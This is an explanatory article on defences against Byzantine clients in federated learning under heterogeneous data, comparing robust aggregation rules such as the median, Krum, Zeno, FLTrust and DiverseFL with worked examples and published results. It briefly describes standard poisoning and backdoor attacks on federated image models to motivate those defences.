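# Bootstrap-gradient checks for Byzantine clients in federated learning with heterogeneous data

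## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and unequal data

A bootstrap-gradient check is a defence for federated learning, a form of machine learning in which a server trains one model from the work of many clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals. The clients send the server their training results but not their data, so the server cannot check a result against the data that produced it. To run a bootstrap-gradient check, the server obtains a small sample of data and computes a gradient on it. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the model, that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest; training moves the model the opposite way. The server then compares each client's result with its own gradient and gives less weight to results that differ too much, or discards them.

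The term "bootstrap gradient" is rare in the literature. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) presents DiverseFL, which computes a "guiding update" for each client on a sample of that client's own data. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares every client's update with a single "server model update". The word "bootstrap" fits that paper's description of a server that starts up trust from its own resources, and is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a dataset. Other papers use the term "reference gradient", which is the plainest name and covers every variant.

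Older defences need no data at the server because they compare the clients with one another. They become less reliable when honest clients differ, which is why a server might want data of its own.

### A round of federated learning

The server holds a model with parameters θ, a vector that often has millions of entries. Each of the n clients has a loss function Fⱼ(θ), which measures how badly the model does on data like that client's. The aim is to find the θ that makes the average loss small:

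F(θ) = (F₁(θ) + … + Fₙ(θ)) / n

Training goes in rounds. In the version that Prakash and colleagues set out, the server first sends the current θ to all clients or to a random subset of them. Client j starts from θⱼ = θ and takes E steps of stochastic gradient descent, each of the form

θⱼ ← θⱼ − α·gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient on a small random batch of the client's data and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The client then sends its update, the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with:

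Δⱼ = θ − θⱼ

The server averages the updates and applies the result:

θ ← θ − (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n

The next round starts from the new θ. Prakash and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and 2,400 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

With one local step (E = 1), the update is α times a gradient, which is why papers use "gradient" and "update" interchangeably. Cao and colleagues reverse the subtraction and have the server add the result, which is equivalent. FedAvg, the most familiar version of the algorithm, weights each update by the size of the client's dataset, which changes the outcome when some clients hold far more data than others.

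Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no fixed weighted sum of the updates, with every weight nonzero, can tolerate even one bad client. To make the plain average of n updates equal some vector U, the bad client sends n·U minus the sum of the other updates. The proof assumes the attacker knows those updates, but a client that doesn't can still ruin a round by sending an enormous update.

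### Faulty clients, poisoned data and poisoned updates

A client is Byzantine if the server can assume nothing about what it sends. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors. In the formulas above, an honest client sends Δⱼ, and a Byzantine one sends an arbitrary vector of the same dimension, which can have very different causes.

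Some clients are faulty rather than malicious, and these are the ones Prakash and colleagues have in mind. Their example is a group of accredited hospitals that sign an agreement to train a cancer model together, some of them in rural areas with unreliable computers. Such a client follows the protocol and holds clean data but sometimes sends a corrupted update. The experiments simulate this by replacing the update with random noise, flipping the sign of every entry, or setting every entry to the same number.

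A client can also poison its data by running the training program faithfully on corrupted examples. In label flipping, the standard test case, the client changes the labels but not the images. Cao and colleagues change label l to M − l − 1, where M is the number of classes and the numbering starts at 0, so among ten digits a 3 becomes a 6 and a 0 becomes a 9. The client then computes a real gradient from the wrong labels and sends it to the server.

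A client that poisons its update has more freedom, because it can skip the training and pick the vector directly. Cao and colleagues point out that such a client can also carry out any attack through the data, by computing the update that the poisoned data would produce and sending that. If the attacker only wants the model to fail, the strongest known method is to work out what the server's rule would have produced without an attack, and then choose vectors that push the result as far as possible in the opposite direction. The attacker may instead want a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose on inputs with a certain trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of an image, and work normally on all others. The usual method is to train on images with the trigger and multiply the resulting update by a large factor, so that averaging does not dilute it.

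A defence that stops one of these may not stop another. For example, the server's test may catch updates from a broken computer but miss those that an attacker has designed to pass it.

Blanchard and colleagues also list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes" as a cause of Byzantine failures. This suits federated learning, where ordinary clients have lopsided data, less well than a data centre, where the operator distributes the data and a lopsided share is a malfunction.

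### Data that differ from client to client

Data are heterogeneous, also called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when their distribution differs between clients. A hospital has data on patients from its region and a phone records its owner's habits, so some heterogeneity is normal.

As a result, two honest clients that receive the same θ can send the server quite different updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, note that bigger batches don't solve this, because they remove random noise, and updates from clients with different classes of data would differ even without noise. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes its own defence, warns that the wider the gap between honest gradients, the more easily an attacker's update passes for an honest one. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient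 Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, point out that the server has to tell the two apart without knowing which clients are honest, and cite a proof that this difficulty puts a lower bound on the error of any robust algorithm.

Most experiments start from an ordinary dataset and make it heterogeneous artificially. One way is to sort the training examples by class and cut the list into equal shares, one per client. Prakash and colleagues do this with 23 clients. On MNIST, each share then has about 2,600 images, while each digit has about 6,000, so each client holds only one or two digits. For a run with 100 clients, they make the split slightly less uneven by cutting the sorted list into more pieces than there are clients and giving each client several at random.

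Cao and colleagues instead use a probability q to control how much the clients' data differ. They split the clients at random into M groups, one for each class. An example of class l goes to group l with probability q and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − q)/(M − 1), and is then given to a random client in that group. When q = 1/M, all clients have the same distribution, and the larger q is, the more they differ. In their example, with 100 clients, ten digits and q = 0.5, an image of a 5 goes to group 5 half the time and to each of the nine other groups with probability 0.5/9, or about 0.056.

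These two set-ups differ more than the shared label "non-IID" suggests. At q = 0.5, about half of the data held by a client in group 5 is fives, and the rest is a mixture of all the other digits. Every client has some examples of each digit, so honest updates have a good deal in common. After sorting and cutting, two honest clients may not share a single class, which makes the second setting a much harder test of a defence.

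### Defences that compare clients with one another

The classic defences keep the round as it is and replace the average with something that a few extreme vectors cannot drag away.

For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. For the trimmed mean, it sorts each parameter's values, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. Because k must be at least the number of Byzantine clients, the trimmed mean works only when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse both rules and show that for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) the trimmed mean learns about as accurately as any algorithm could with the same data and the same number of Byzantine clients. They assume that all clients draw their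 data from one distribution.

Krum looks at whole vectors. An obvious idea would be to choose the update that is closest to all the others, but two Byzantine clients can defeat that: one sends a vector so far away that it shifts the centre of the whole set, and the other sends exactly that shifted centre. Blanchard and colleagues therefore ignore distant vectors. Suppose at most f of the n clients are Byzantine. For each update Δᵢ the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

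score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over those n − f − 2 neighbours j

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the global update and discards the rest. The guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n and that the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, with a spread that is small compared with the length of the true gradient.

All three rules assume that honest updates form a cluster and that any update outside it is suspect. This assumption holds only when clients have similar data. Otherwise, an honest client with unusual data falls outside the cluster, and none of the rules can distinguish it from a Byzantine client.

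### Five clients

A small example makes the trouble visible. Take a model with only two parameters, and read the first entry of an update as progress on the common classes and the second as progress on a rare class. Honest clients A, B and C hold common classes and each send (1, 0). Honest client D holds the rare class and sends (0, 1). Byzantine client E sends (0, −1), which undoes D's work. A server that knew who was honest would average A, B, C and D. The rules give this:

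| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest clients | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Average of all five | (0.6, 0) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 0) |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | (0.67, 0) |
| Krum with f = 1 | (1, 0) |

The median of the first entries 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 is 1, and the median of the second entries 0, 0, 0, 1, −1 is 0. If the clients keep sending such updates, the model never learns D's class. This happens even without the attacker E, because the median of the updates from A, B, C and D is still (1, 0).

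With n = 5 and f = 1, which just satisfies Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n, Krum scores each client by the sum of squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. A, B and C coincide, so each scores 0. D, the honest client with the rare class, is at squared distance 2 from each of those three and 4 from E, so it scores 2 + 2 = 4. E, the attacker, also scores 4. Reflecting the picture in the horizontal axis swaps D and E and leaves A, B and C in place, so any rule that uses only the distances between updates must treat D and E alike. If the rule is strict, it drops both; if it is lenient enough to keep both, E cancels D, as in the plain average.

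Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, found the same trade-off when they trained on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients under an attacker's control. Accuracy fell with both kinds of aggregation rule. Rules designed to include every honest client let in many more Byzantine updates once the data were heterogeneous. Rules that combine fewer updates kept the attackers out but also excluded honest clients, so the result drifted away from the honest average.

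### How much accuracy is at stake

Karimireddy and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an odd number of clients hold values that alternate between +1 and −1. The true average is close to 0, yet the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. They also trained a model on MNIST with 20 clients and no attacker, after removing examples so that each class was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. Both Krum and the median had stayed above 97% with identically distributed data. They attribute the drop to models learning only the two or three most common classes, so that the rest are ignored, as D is in the five-client example.

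They also built an attack based on this, in which the Byzantine clients all copy one honest client. Nothing they send is abnormal in itself, but the copied client is counted several times. With 5 Byzantine clients out of 25 and heterogeneous data, accuracy fell to 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum, while plain averaging, which has no defence, kept 92.73%.

Those are handwritten digits that researchers divided up deliberately. More recently, Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used the existing divisions between real hospitals, training a classifier of skin lesions on images from six centres. The largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest 1.9%. All six were honest, but the server still guarded against one attacker. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes the same weight. Plain averaging scored 49.6%, the trimmed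 mean 46.5%, the median 44.3% and Krum 23.2%.

On the skin images, the median cut the largest centre's influence to about half of the one-sixth share that an equal vote would give it. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, the same rule discounted the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients in the training data. Both centres sent updates far from everyone else's. These rules penalise a hospital for being unusual, whether because it is tiny or because it has most of the patients.

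The classic defences still reduced the damage from attacks. When one of the six skin centres turned Byzantine, plain averaging lost 9.4 points on average across the attacks, while the robust rules lost between 2.2 and 5.5. On the heart records, with no attacker present, the median scored 72.8% against 70.9% for plain averaging. Malkani trained only the last layer of the skin model, using features from a fixed network, and full training might change the figures. Still, Krum's collapse does not seem specific to that set-up. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 100 clients by drawing each client's mix of classes at random. With no attack, accuracy averaged over the whole of training was 26.8% for Krum, 48.0% for the median and 55.2% for the trimmed mean. They did not test plain averaging, so their results rank the defences but don't show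 how much accuracy each one loses relative to it.

Some fixes need no data on the server. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of s, and applies the median or Krum to the group averages. Mixing makes the inputs more alike, but one Byzantine client now corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can grow s-fold. This trade-off is poor in a small federation. As Malkani observes, with six hospitals and one attacker, pairing leaves only three groups, and with four hospitals the method does not work at all. Another rule, centred clipping, keeps every update but shortens those too far from a running estimate of the average. It came within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the skin images and matched it on the thinned-out MNIST. It treats honest but unusual clients much better than the median does.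 The mirror argument still applies, though, because if the running estimate lies on the horizontal axis, clipping shortens D and E by the same amount and they still cancel.

The five vectors contain no information about which direction along the second axis lowers the error on the rare class. With a few labelled examples of that class, the server could compute the direction itself. However, Tripathi and colleagues object that a server that trains on people's phones often has no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines the privacy that led people to choose federated learning. Whether a little labelled data is worth that loss of privacy depends on how much the server gains from it.

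## Judging every client against one trusted sample

The first defences to give the server its own data came from distributed computing, where the server often holds the whole dataset and sends parts of it to other machines. Such a server can keep a few examples without compromising anyone's privacy and use them to judge updates. This can work even when most clients are Byzantine, whereas the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need an honest majority.

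### Zeno and the distance test

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2019, judge a gradient by trying it out. The server draws a small sample, measures the model's average loss f on it, and gives each client's gradient u the score

score(u) = f(θ) − f(θ − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where γ is the learning rate and ρ a small constant. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server took a step along u alone. The last term penalises long gradients, because a big step does more damage if it turns out to be wrong. The server then averages the n − b gradients with the highest scores and drops the other b. It must set b at least as high as the number of Byzantine clients, but that number can be anything below n, so one honest client is enough.

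For a small step, the loss falls by roughly γ times the inner product of u with the gradient of f. Zeno therefore approximately compares each client with a reference gradient, without computing one. The server draws a new sample every round after the clients' gradients arrive, so an attacker cannot fit a gradient to the sample.

In the experiments, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10 and the server scored them on four images at a time. When 12 of the 20 sent a gradient with its sign reversed, plain averaging, the median and Krum all diverged, but Zeno did not. Xie and colleagues also gave each client a separate share of the training data, so that honest gradients differed. Zeno still made progress, while the other rules did much worse, especially Krum. However, the server drew its scoring images from the complete dataset, which a federated server does not have.

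Cao and Lai, in *Robust Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, a conference poster from 2018, compute the reference gradient outright. (Xinyang Cao is a different researcher from Xiaoyu Cao, the first author of *FLTrust*.) The server picks a small sample at the start and keeps it. Every round it computes a gradient g₀ on that sample, and it accepts a client's gradient g only if

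‖g − g₀‖ ≤ ξ‖g₀‖

It then averages the accepted gradients together with g₀. The rule checks both direction and length, since it accepts every gradient inside a ball around g₀. If ξ is below 1, every gradient in the ball is within an angle of arcsin ξ of g₀. The poster uses 50 server examples and ξ = 0.975, which allows angles up to 77 degrees.

In *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2019), Cao and Lai shrink ξ in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size. With 1,000 examples, they used ξ = 0.267, or about 15 degrees. They prove that honest gradients then pass with high probability if the sample is large enough, but they assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution. If an honest client has unusual data, its gradient stays far from g₀ however many examples the server has, so a larger sample only makes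 the test stricter for that client.

Cao and Lai also ran the test on real images, with 50 clients and 200 images at the server. The tasks were to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and cars from planes. With 30 Byzantine clients, Krum and a median-based rule failed, while the distance test and Zeno stayed accurate and beat a model trained on the 200 images alone. The distance test did better than Zeno when Zeno kept only the five best gradients per round, but the two performed about equally when Zeno kept 20, the number of honest clients. The advantage of the distance test is therefore that the server doesn't have to guess how many clients are honest, though it has to choose ξ instead.

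A third method, *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020), uses the server's data to compute a reputation score for each client and weights each client's gradient by its score. Weighting avoids having to either accept or reject each client outright, and the best-known check of this kind also uses weights.

### How FLTrust weighs an update

Cao and colleagues brought the idea to federated learning with FLTrust, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2021. The server in federated learning starts with no data, so it has to collect a small, clean set of labelled examples, 100 by default, to judge every client. Cao and colleagues call this set the root dataset. Fang, one of the co-authors, had earlier used such a set to remove suspicious updates, but they report that this was ineffective in many cases. FLTrust reweights and rescales the updates instead.

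In each round the server trains on the root dataset as if it were a client. It starts from the current θ, takes the same number of steps as the clients, and obtains its own update Δ₀, the reference gradient. For each client it then computes the cosine of the angle between the two updates,

cᵢ = ⟨Δᵢ, Δ₀⟩ / (‖Δᵢ‖·‖Δ₀‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The client's trust score is the cosine with negative values set to zero:

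wᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

This operation is known as ReLU in machine learning. Next, the server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the average, weighted by the trust scores:

Δ = Σ wᵢ·(‖Δ₀‖/‖Δᵢ‖)·Δᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The trust score is a direction test because it depends only on the angle between an update and the reference gradient. FLTrust has no length test comparing an update with the reference gradient, because rescaling makes all the lengths equal. An attacker therefore gains nothing by multiplying an update by 100. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues want because they consider short updates more likely to come from honest clients.

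The server needs neither an estimate of the number of Byzantine clients nor a threshold. It also ignores the size of each client's dataset. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies FLTrust to fine-tuning an image classifier, notes that a client's influence therefore depends only on the direction of its update. If every trust score is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the server in *Federated Art Chase* applies its own update Δ₀ instead. Otherwise, the average does not include Δ₀.

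### Results with 100 trusted examples

Most of Cao and colleagues' experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and heterogeneous data with q = 0.5, so about half of each client's examples came from one class. Every client took one local step in every round. The 100 root examples were drawn at random from the same pool as the clients' data, which makes them as representative as a sample of that size can be.

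The attacks included label flipping, a backdoor with scaled-up updates, and two attacks that choose their vectors to do the most damage to Krum and to the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10 the models had these error rates:

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Label flipping | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
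| Aimed at Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Aimed at trimmed mean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Scaled backdoor | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.90. FLTrust's error stayed between 0.18 and 0.20, including under an attack that Cao and colleagues designed against it. Plain averaging with no attacker had an error of 0.16. The backdoor worked on 2% of the images with the trigger under FLTrust, compared with 96% under the median and the trimmed mean.

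The other five datasets gave similar results. In one of them, the clients were 30 smartphone users, and the task was to recognise from sensor readings whether someone was walking, sitting or lying down. Across all six datasets, FLTrust's error under the untargeted attacks was at most 0.04 above that of plain averaging without an attacker. On MNIST with q = 0.5, its error stayed low with up to 90% of the clients Byzantine.

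Even with so few honest clients, FLTrust does much better than training on the root dataset alone. A model trained only on the 100 MNIST images had an error of 0.21, against 0.05 for FLTrust with no attack and at most 0.06 under attack. The root dataset is too small to train a good model but large enough to indicate which clients are helping. Cao and colleagues varied its size from 50 to 500 images and found that 100 were enough and that more brought only a slight improvement.

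They also tested the rule with parts removed, again on MNIST with q = 0.5. Without rescaling, the error stayed at 0.08 or less under most attacks but rose to 0.94 under the scaled backdoor, because nothing then limits the length of an update. Shortening only the long updates gave an error of 0.06 throughout, so lengthening the short ones adds very little on this dataset.

Without ReLU, a client with a negative cosine gets a negative weight, so the server adds its update in reverse. The weights can also nearly cancel in the denominator, which makes the result huge. Removing ReLU raised the error to at least 0.90 under every attack, and from 0.05 to 0.28 with no attack. When nobody attacks, ReLU makes a difference only if some honest update has a negative cosine, so the increase to 0.28 implies that this happened often enough to affect accuracy. FLTrust gives such clients no weight in that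 round. Cao and colleagues attribute its accuracy to its considering all the updates, but it apparently ignores some honest ones regularly, even with moderately heterogeneous data and a representative root dataset. Part of the cause may be noise, because each round's server update came from a random batch of 32 of the 100 images.

### The five clients again

In the five-client example, A, B and C send (1, 0), honest D sends (0, 1) for the rare class, and Byzantine E sends (0, −1). Suppose that the root dataset is perfectly representative, so that the reference gradient is the honest average, (0.75, 0.25). FLTrust then computes these cosines:

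- A, B and C: 0.95 each
- D: 0.32
- E: −0.32, which ReLU turns into 0

The reference gradient distinguishes D from E, which no rule based on distances between clients could do. E has no influence, and D has only a third as much as A. The weighted average is (0.71, 0.08), and the rare direction's share of the total falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

If the root dataset has no examples of the rare class, the reference gradient is (1, 0). D and E are both at right angles to it, so they get weight zero and the result is (1, 0), as with the median. The mirror argument applies again because the reflection that swaps D and E leaves this reference gradient unchanged.

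The forerunners behave differently on the same updates:

| Rule | Reference (0.75, 0.25) | Reference (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeno, dropping one | (0.75, 0.25) | D and E tie |
| Zeno, dropping two | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Distance test, ξ = 0.975 | (0.94, 0.06) | (1, 0) |
| FLTrust | (0.71, 0.08) | (1, 0) |

With a small step, Zeno ranks A, B and C first, D next and E last. If the server knows there is exactly one Byzantine client, it drops E and recovers the honest average. If it drops two clients to be safe, it also loses D. The distance test rejects D at ξ = 0.975, so the small second entry comes only from the server's own gradient. To accept D, the server would need ξ of at least 1.34. At that setting, an attacker could pass the test by sending −0.34 times the reference gradient, which points in exactly the wrong direction.

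FLTrust's discount on rare data gets steeper the rarer the data are. Let a share p of the honest clients send updates in one direction and the rest send updates at right angles to it, all of the same length, and let the root dataset reflect this mix. Each client's cosine is then proportional to its group's share, and so is the number of clients in the group. The group's total influence is therefore proportional to the square of its share:

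p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.25 this is 0.10, as in the example. For one client in twenty, p = 0.05, it is 0.003, so the group has about one-eighteenth of the influence it would have if all clients were weighted equally. Real updates are seldom at right angles, and any overlap between the groups reduces the effect.

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 could not have revealed this discount. The classes are about equally common and the clients form ten groups of equal size, so their shares remain equal when squared. The discount would appear in a federation where one hospital out of twenty sees a different kind of patient.

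### A root dataset biased towards one class

Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets that do not match the clients' data. They took a chosen fraction of the 100 examples from a single class and drew the rest at random from the other classes. With ten classes, a fraction of 0.1 means no bias. At 0.4, one class has 40 examples and each of the others about seven. The error rates with q = 0.5 were:

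| Fraction from one class | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, attack aimed at Krum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, attack aimed at trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Up to 0.4, the damage is small. At higher values, the defence fails first under attack and then even without one. At 0.8 on CIFAR-10, with only about two examples of each minor class, the model learned nothing even though all clients were honest, so a server with such a root dataset would have done better with no defence.

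The breakdown comes at different points in different experiments. With the smartphone users, whose model was a simple logistic regression, the error without an attack was still only 0.07 at a fraction of 0.8. When the MNIST clients all had the same distribution, the error under the attack aimed at Krum was 0.89 at a fraction of 0.6, compared with 0.12 when q = 0.5. Perhaps a biased reference gradient does less harm when some clients share its bias, but Cao and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

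These tests vary the root dataset and keep the clients' data fixed. Every class has at least a few examples in the root dataset until the last column, where nine classes are missing. The tests don't cover the more realistic case in between, where the root dataset is sound except for one missing class.

### Later tests

Independent tests have been less favourable. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) started from the official FLTrust code and the same q = 0.5 split but could not reproduce the high accuracy on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the original runs used an undisclosed starting point or extra preparation of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, plain averaging reached 89.4% accuracy under label flipping, compared with 88.1% for FLTrust, though they consider margins of that size partly noise.

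Rassou and Gonzalez also used camera-trap photographs from the Karoo semi-desert, the Kruger savanna and the Serengeti grassland. Each landscape had ten clients, and the model had to recognise 151 categories. Plain averaging did best in all three conditions they tried, including the two with attackers. It has no defence, so the attacks were probably weak in this setting, but the one aimed at the trimmed mean still cut FLTrust's accuracy by about a third, from 0.638 without an attack to 0.430. Rassou and Gonzalez had little computing power and stopped after 200 rounds.

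*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports mixed results for FLTrust on heterogeneous data. Under an untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust kept accuracy at 88.5%, compared with 56.0% for plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller, 63.5% to 57.5%. However, a backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST succeeded 49.5% of the time against FLTrust and only 18.4% of the time against plain averaging. Cao and colleagues measured backdoor success rates of at most 3% for FLTrust with a representative root dataset.

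*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) isolates the direction test and provides the clearest evidence on strongly heterogeneous data. The server discards any update with a negative cosine and combines the rest with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The paper divides CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw a random mix of classes for each client. A lower Dirichlet parameter makes the mixes more uneven. At 0.3 most clients have a few dominant classes, and at 0.1 often only one or two. The server has 900 images from a different dataset that contains no frogs, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

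With no attackers, the direction test lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3% at 0.3, and from 71.4% to 61.9% at 0.1. The server's images were the same in both cases, so the drop roughly doubled because the clients differed more. Mai and colleagues also tried a filter that resembles Zeno and always discards the lowest-scoring half of the updates. At 0.1, accuracy with this filter was 67.4%, so it did less harm than the direction test.

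The direction test also lowered accuracy when there were attackers. With 30% of the clients Byzantine and the parameter at 0.1, accuracy was 61.4% without a filter and 43.6% with the direction test. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median already tolerates a minority of attackers, and that the filter removes honest updates the median relies on. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the test lowered accuracy by less than two points without attackers but by about 12 with them. These figures do not apply directly to FLTrust, which gives graded weights and rescales the updates, but FLTrust does give zero weight to the same clients that this filter discards.

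Other recent papers report effects in the same direction. *FedIDM* (2026) reports that FLTrust can perform worse when the root dataset deviates from the overall distribution. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) reports that a different check, which also uses a shared validation sample, kept fewer honest clients as their data became more uneven. The overall acceptance rates do not show which honest clients the check rejected, or whether they were mainly clients with unusual data or small datasets.

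### Collecting the root dataset

Critics object that a server often cannot get a representative sample. In *LiD-FL*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025) write that such a sample is hard to gather and that privacy-sensitive applications rule it out. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that the server has one, because the clients' data never leave their devices and the server cannot know how the data are distributed. Fang, who shared first authorship of *FLTrust*, also co-wrote that paper.

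Cao and colleagues had anticipated the point about effort. A hundred examples are few enough to collect and label by hand, which they consider affordable in many cases. For digit recognition, the service provider can pay people to label some digits. They also cite Google, which had its employees type on its Gboard phone keyboard to get clean data for next-word prediction. Neither method requires clients to hand over data, which also answers part of the privacy objection.

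Sometimes the server already has clean data it can use as the root dataset. In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider trains a model on its own clean images before clients fine-tune it, so it can keep 100 of those images per class for this purpose. Many federations that adapt an existing model could do the same, provided that the clients' data resemble what the provider trained on.

The reply is convincing on cost but less convincing on representativeness. Dou and colleagues go too far in asking for a sample that mirrors the clients' distribution, since FLTrust tolerated a sample with 40 examples of one class and seven of each other class. The server still has to know which kinds of data exist and find some of each. That is easy for ten digits but harder for a keyboard, since, as Rassou and Gonzalez observe, people in Wisconsin may use language differently from people in Alabama, and a company's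 employees may resemble neither. In medicine, the missing examples may exist only at the hospital with the unusual patients.

A better root dataset would solve only part of the problem, because D lost influence even when the reference gradient was the exact honest average. Comparing every client with one reference gradient measures how typical each client is of the whole federation, and an honest client with rare data is not typical.

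## Judging each client against a sample of its own data

In DiverseFL, the server checks whether each update fits the data of the client that sent it. Comparing clients with each other makes an honest client with rare data look suspicious, and comparing them with the federation as a whole gives that client little weight. For example, a hospital with unusual patients should send an unusual update, and a server that holds a few of that hospital's records can compute roughly what the update should look like.

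Prakash and Avestimehr proposed the method in October 2020. The experiments come from a 2022 version with more co-authors. By then, the researchers were presenting the method mainly as protection against faulty devices.

### How DiverseFL works

Each client sends the server a random sample of its data, usually 1% to 3%, once before training starts. Because the sample is random, its class proportions roughly match those of the client's full data. When 23 clients split MNIST, a 1% sample is 26 images and a 3% sample is 78. The server stores the samples in an enclave, a hardware-protected area of its processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

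A round then goes as follows:

1. The participating clients train from the current model θ and return their updates Δⱼ as usual.
2. The server imitates each client's training on that client's sample. It starts from the same θ, takes the same number of steps with the same learning rate, and obtains a guiding update Gⱼ.
3. The server accepts Δⱼ only if it passes both the direction test and the length test:

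   Δⱼ·Gⱼ > 0

   0.5 < ‖Δⱼ‖ / ‖Gⱼ‖ < 2

4. The server averages the accepted updates, all with equal weight, and applies the result to the model.

With one local step, the guiding update is a guiding gradient times the learning rate, and the tests come out the same for either.

The server keeps the same sample throughout but recomputes the guiding update from each round's model. It also judges every client afresh each round, so a client whose computer fails in one round is excluded from that round and included again in the next. As with FLTrust, the server does not need to know how many clients are Byzantine.

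Both tests are loose. The direction test accepts any angle below 90 degrees, and the length test allows an update to be from half to twice as long as predicted. Cao and Lai's distance test was about as loose at ξ = 0.975, but it used the same reference gradient for every client.

### Why the server needs both tests

Prakash and colleagues simulated five kinds of bad update. Four are the faults and the label flipping described earlier, and the fifth is a backdoor whose update the attacker multiplies by 5. The two tests catch different ones:

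| Bad update | Direction test | Length test |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign flipped | Catches it | Misses it, since the length is unchanged |
| Labels flipped | Catches it almost always | Catches it some of the time |
| Random noise | Catches about half | Catches it if the noise is large |
| Same number in every entry | Depends on the sign of the guiding update's sum | Catches it if the number is large |
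| Backdoor, multiplied by 5 | Can miss it | Catches it if the original length was normal |

Random noise is unrelated to the guiding update, so their inner product is as likely to be positive as negative. A server that used only the direction test would therefore accept about half of such updates, and one very long vector is enough to ruin an average. If it used only the length test, it would accept a perfectly reversed update.

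Label flipping is less obvious, but we can work through it by hand for softmax regression, the simplest model in the experiments. The model turns an image x into a list p of ten probabilities, one per digit. If the label is y, the gradient is the product of x and p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. A training step therefore raises the model's output for the labelled digit and lowers its outputs for the others, with the largest decreases for digits to which it gives a high probability.

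Suppose a Byzantine client has a picture of a 3 and labels it 7, while the server's sample contains the same picture with the correct label. The inner product of the two gradients then has the same sign as

(p − e₃)·(p − e₇) = (p₀² + … + p₉²) − p₃ − p₇

An untrained model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so this is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The two gradients have the same length and are 96 degrees apart. The client fails the direction test by only six degrees and passes the length test.

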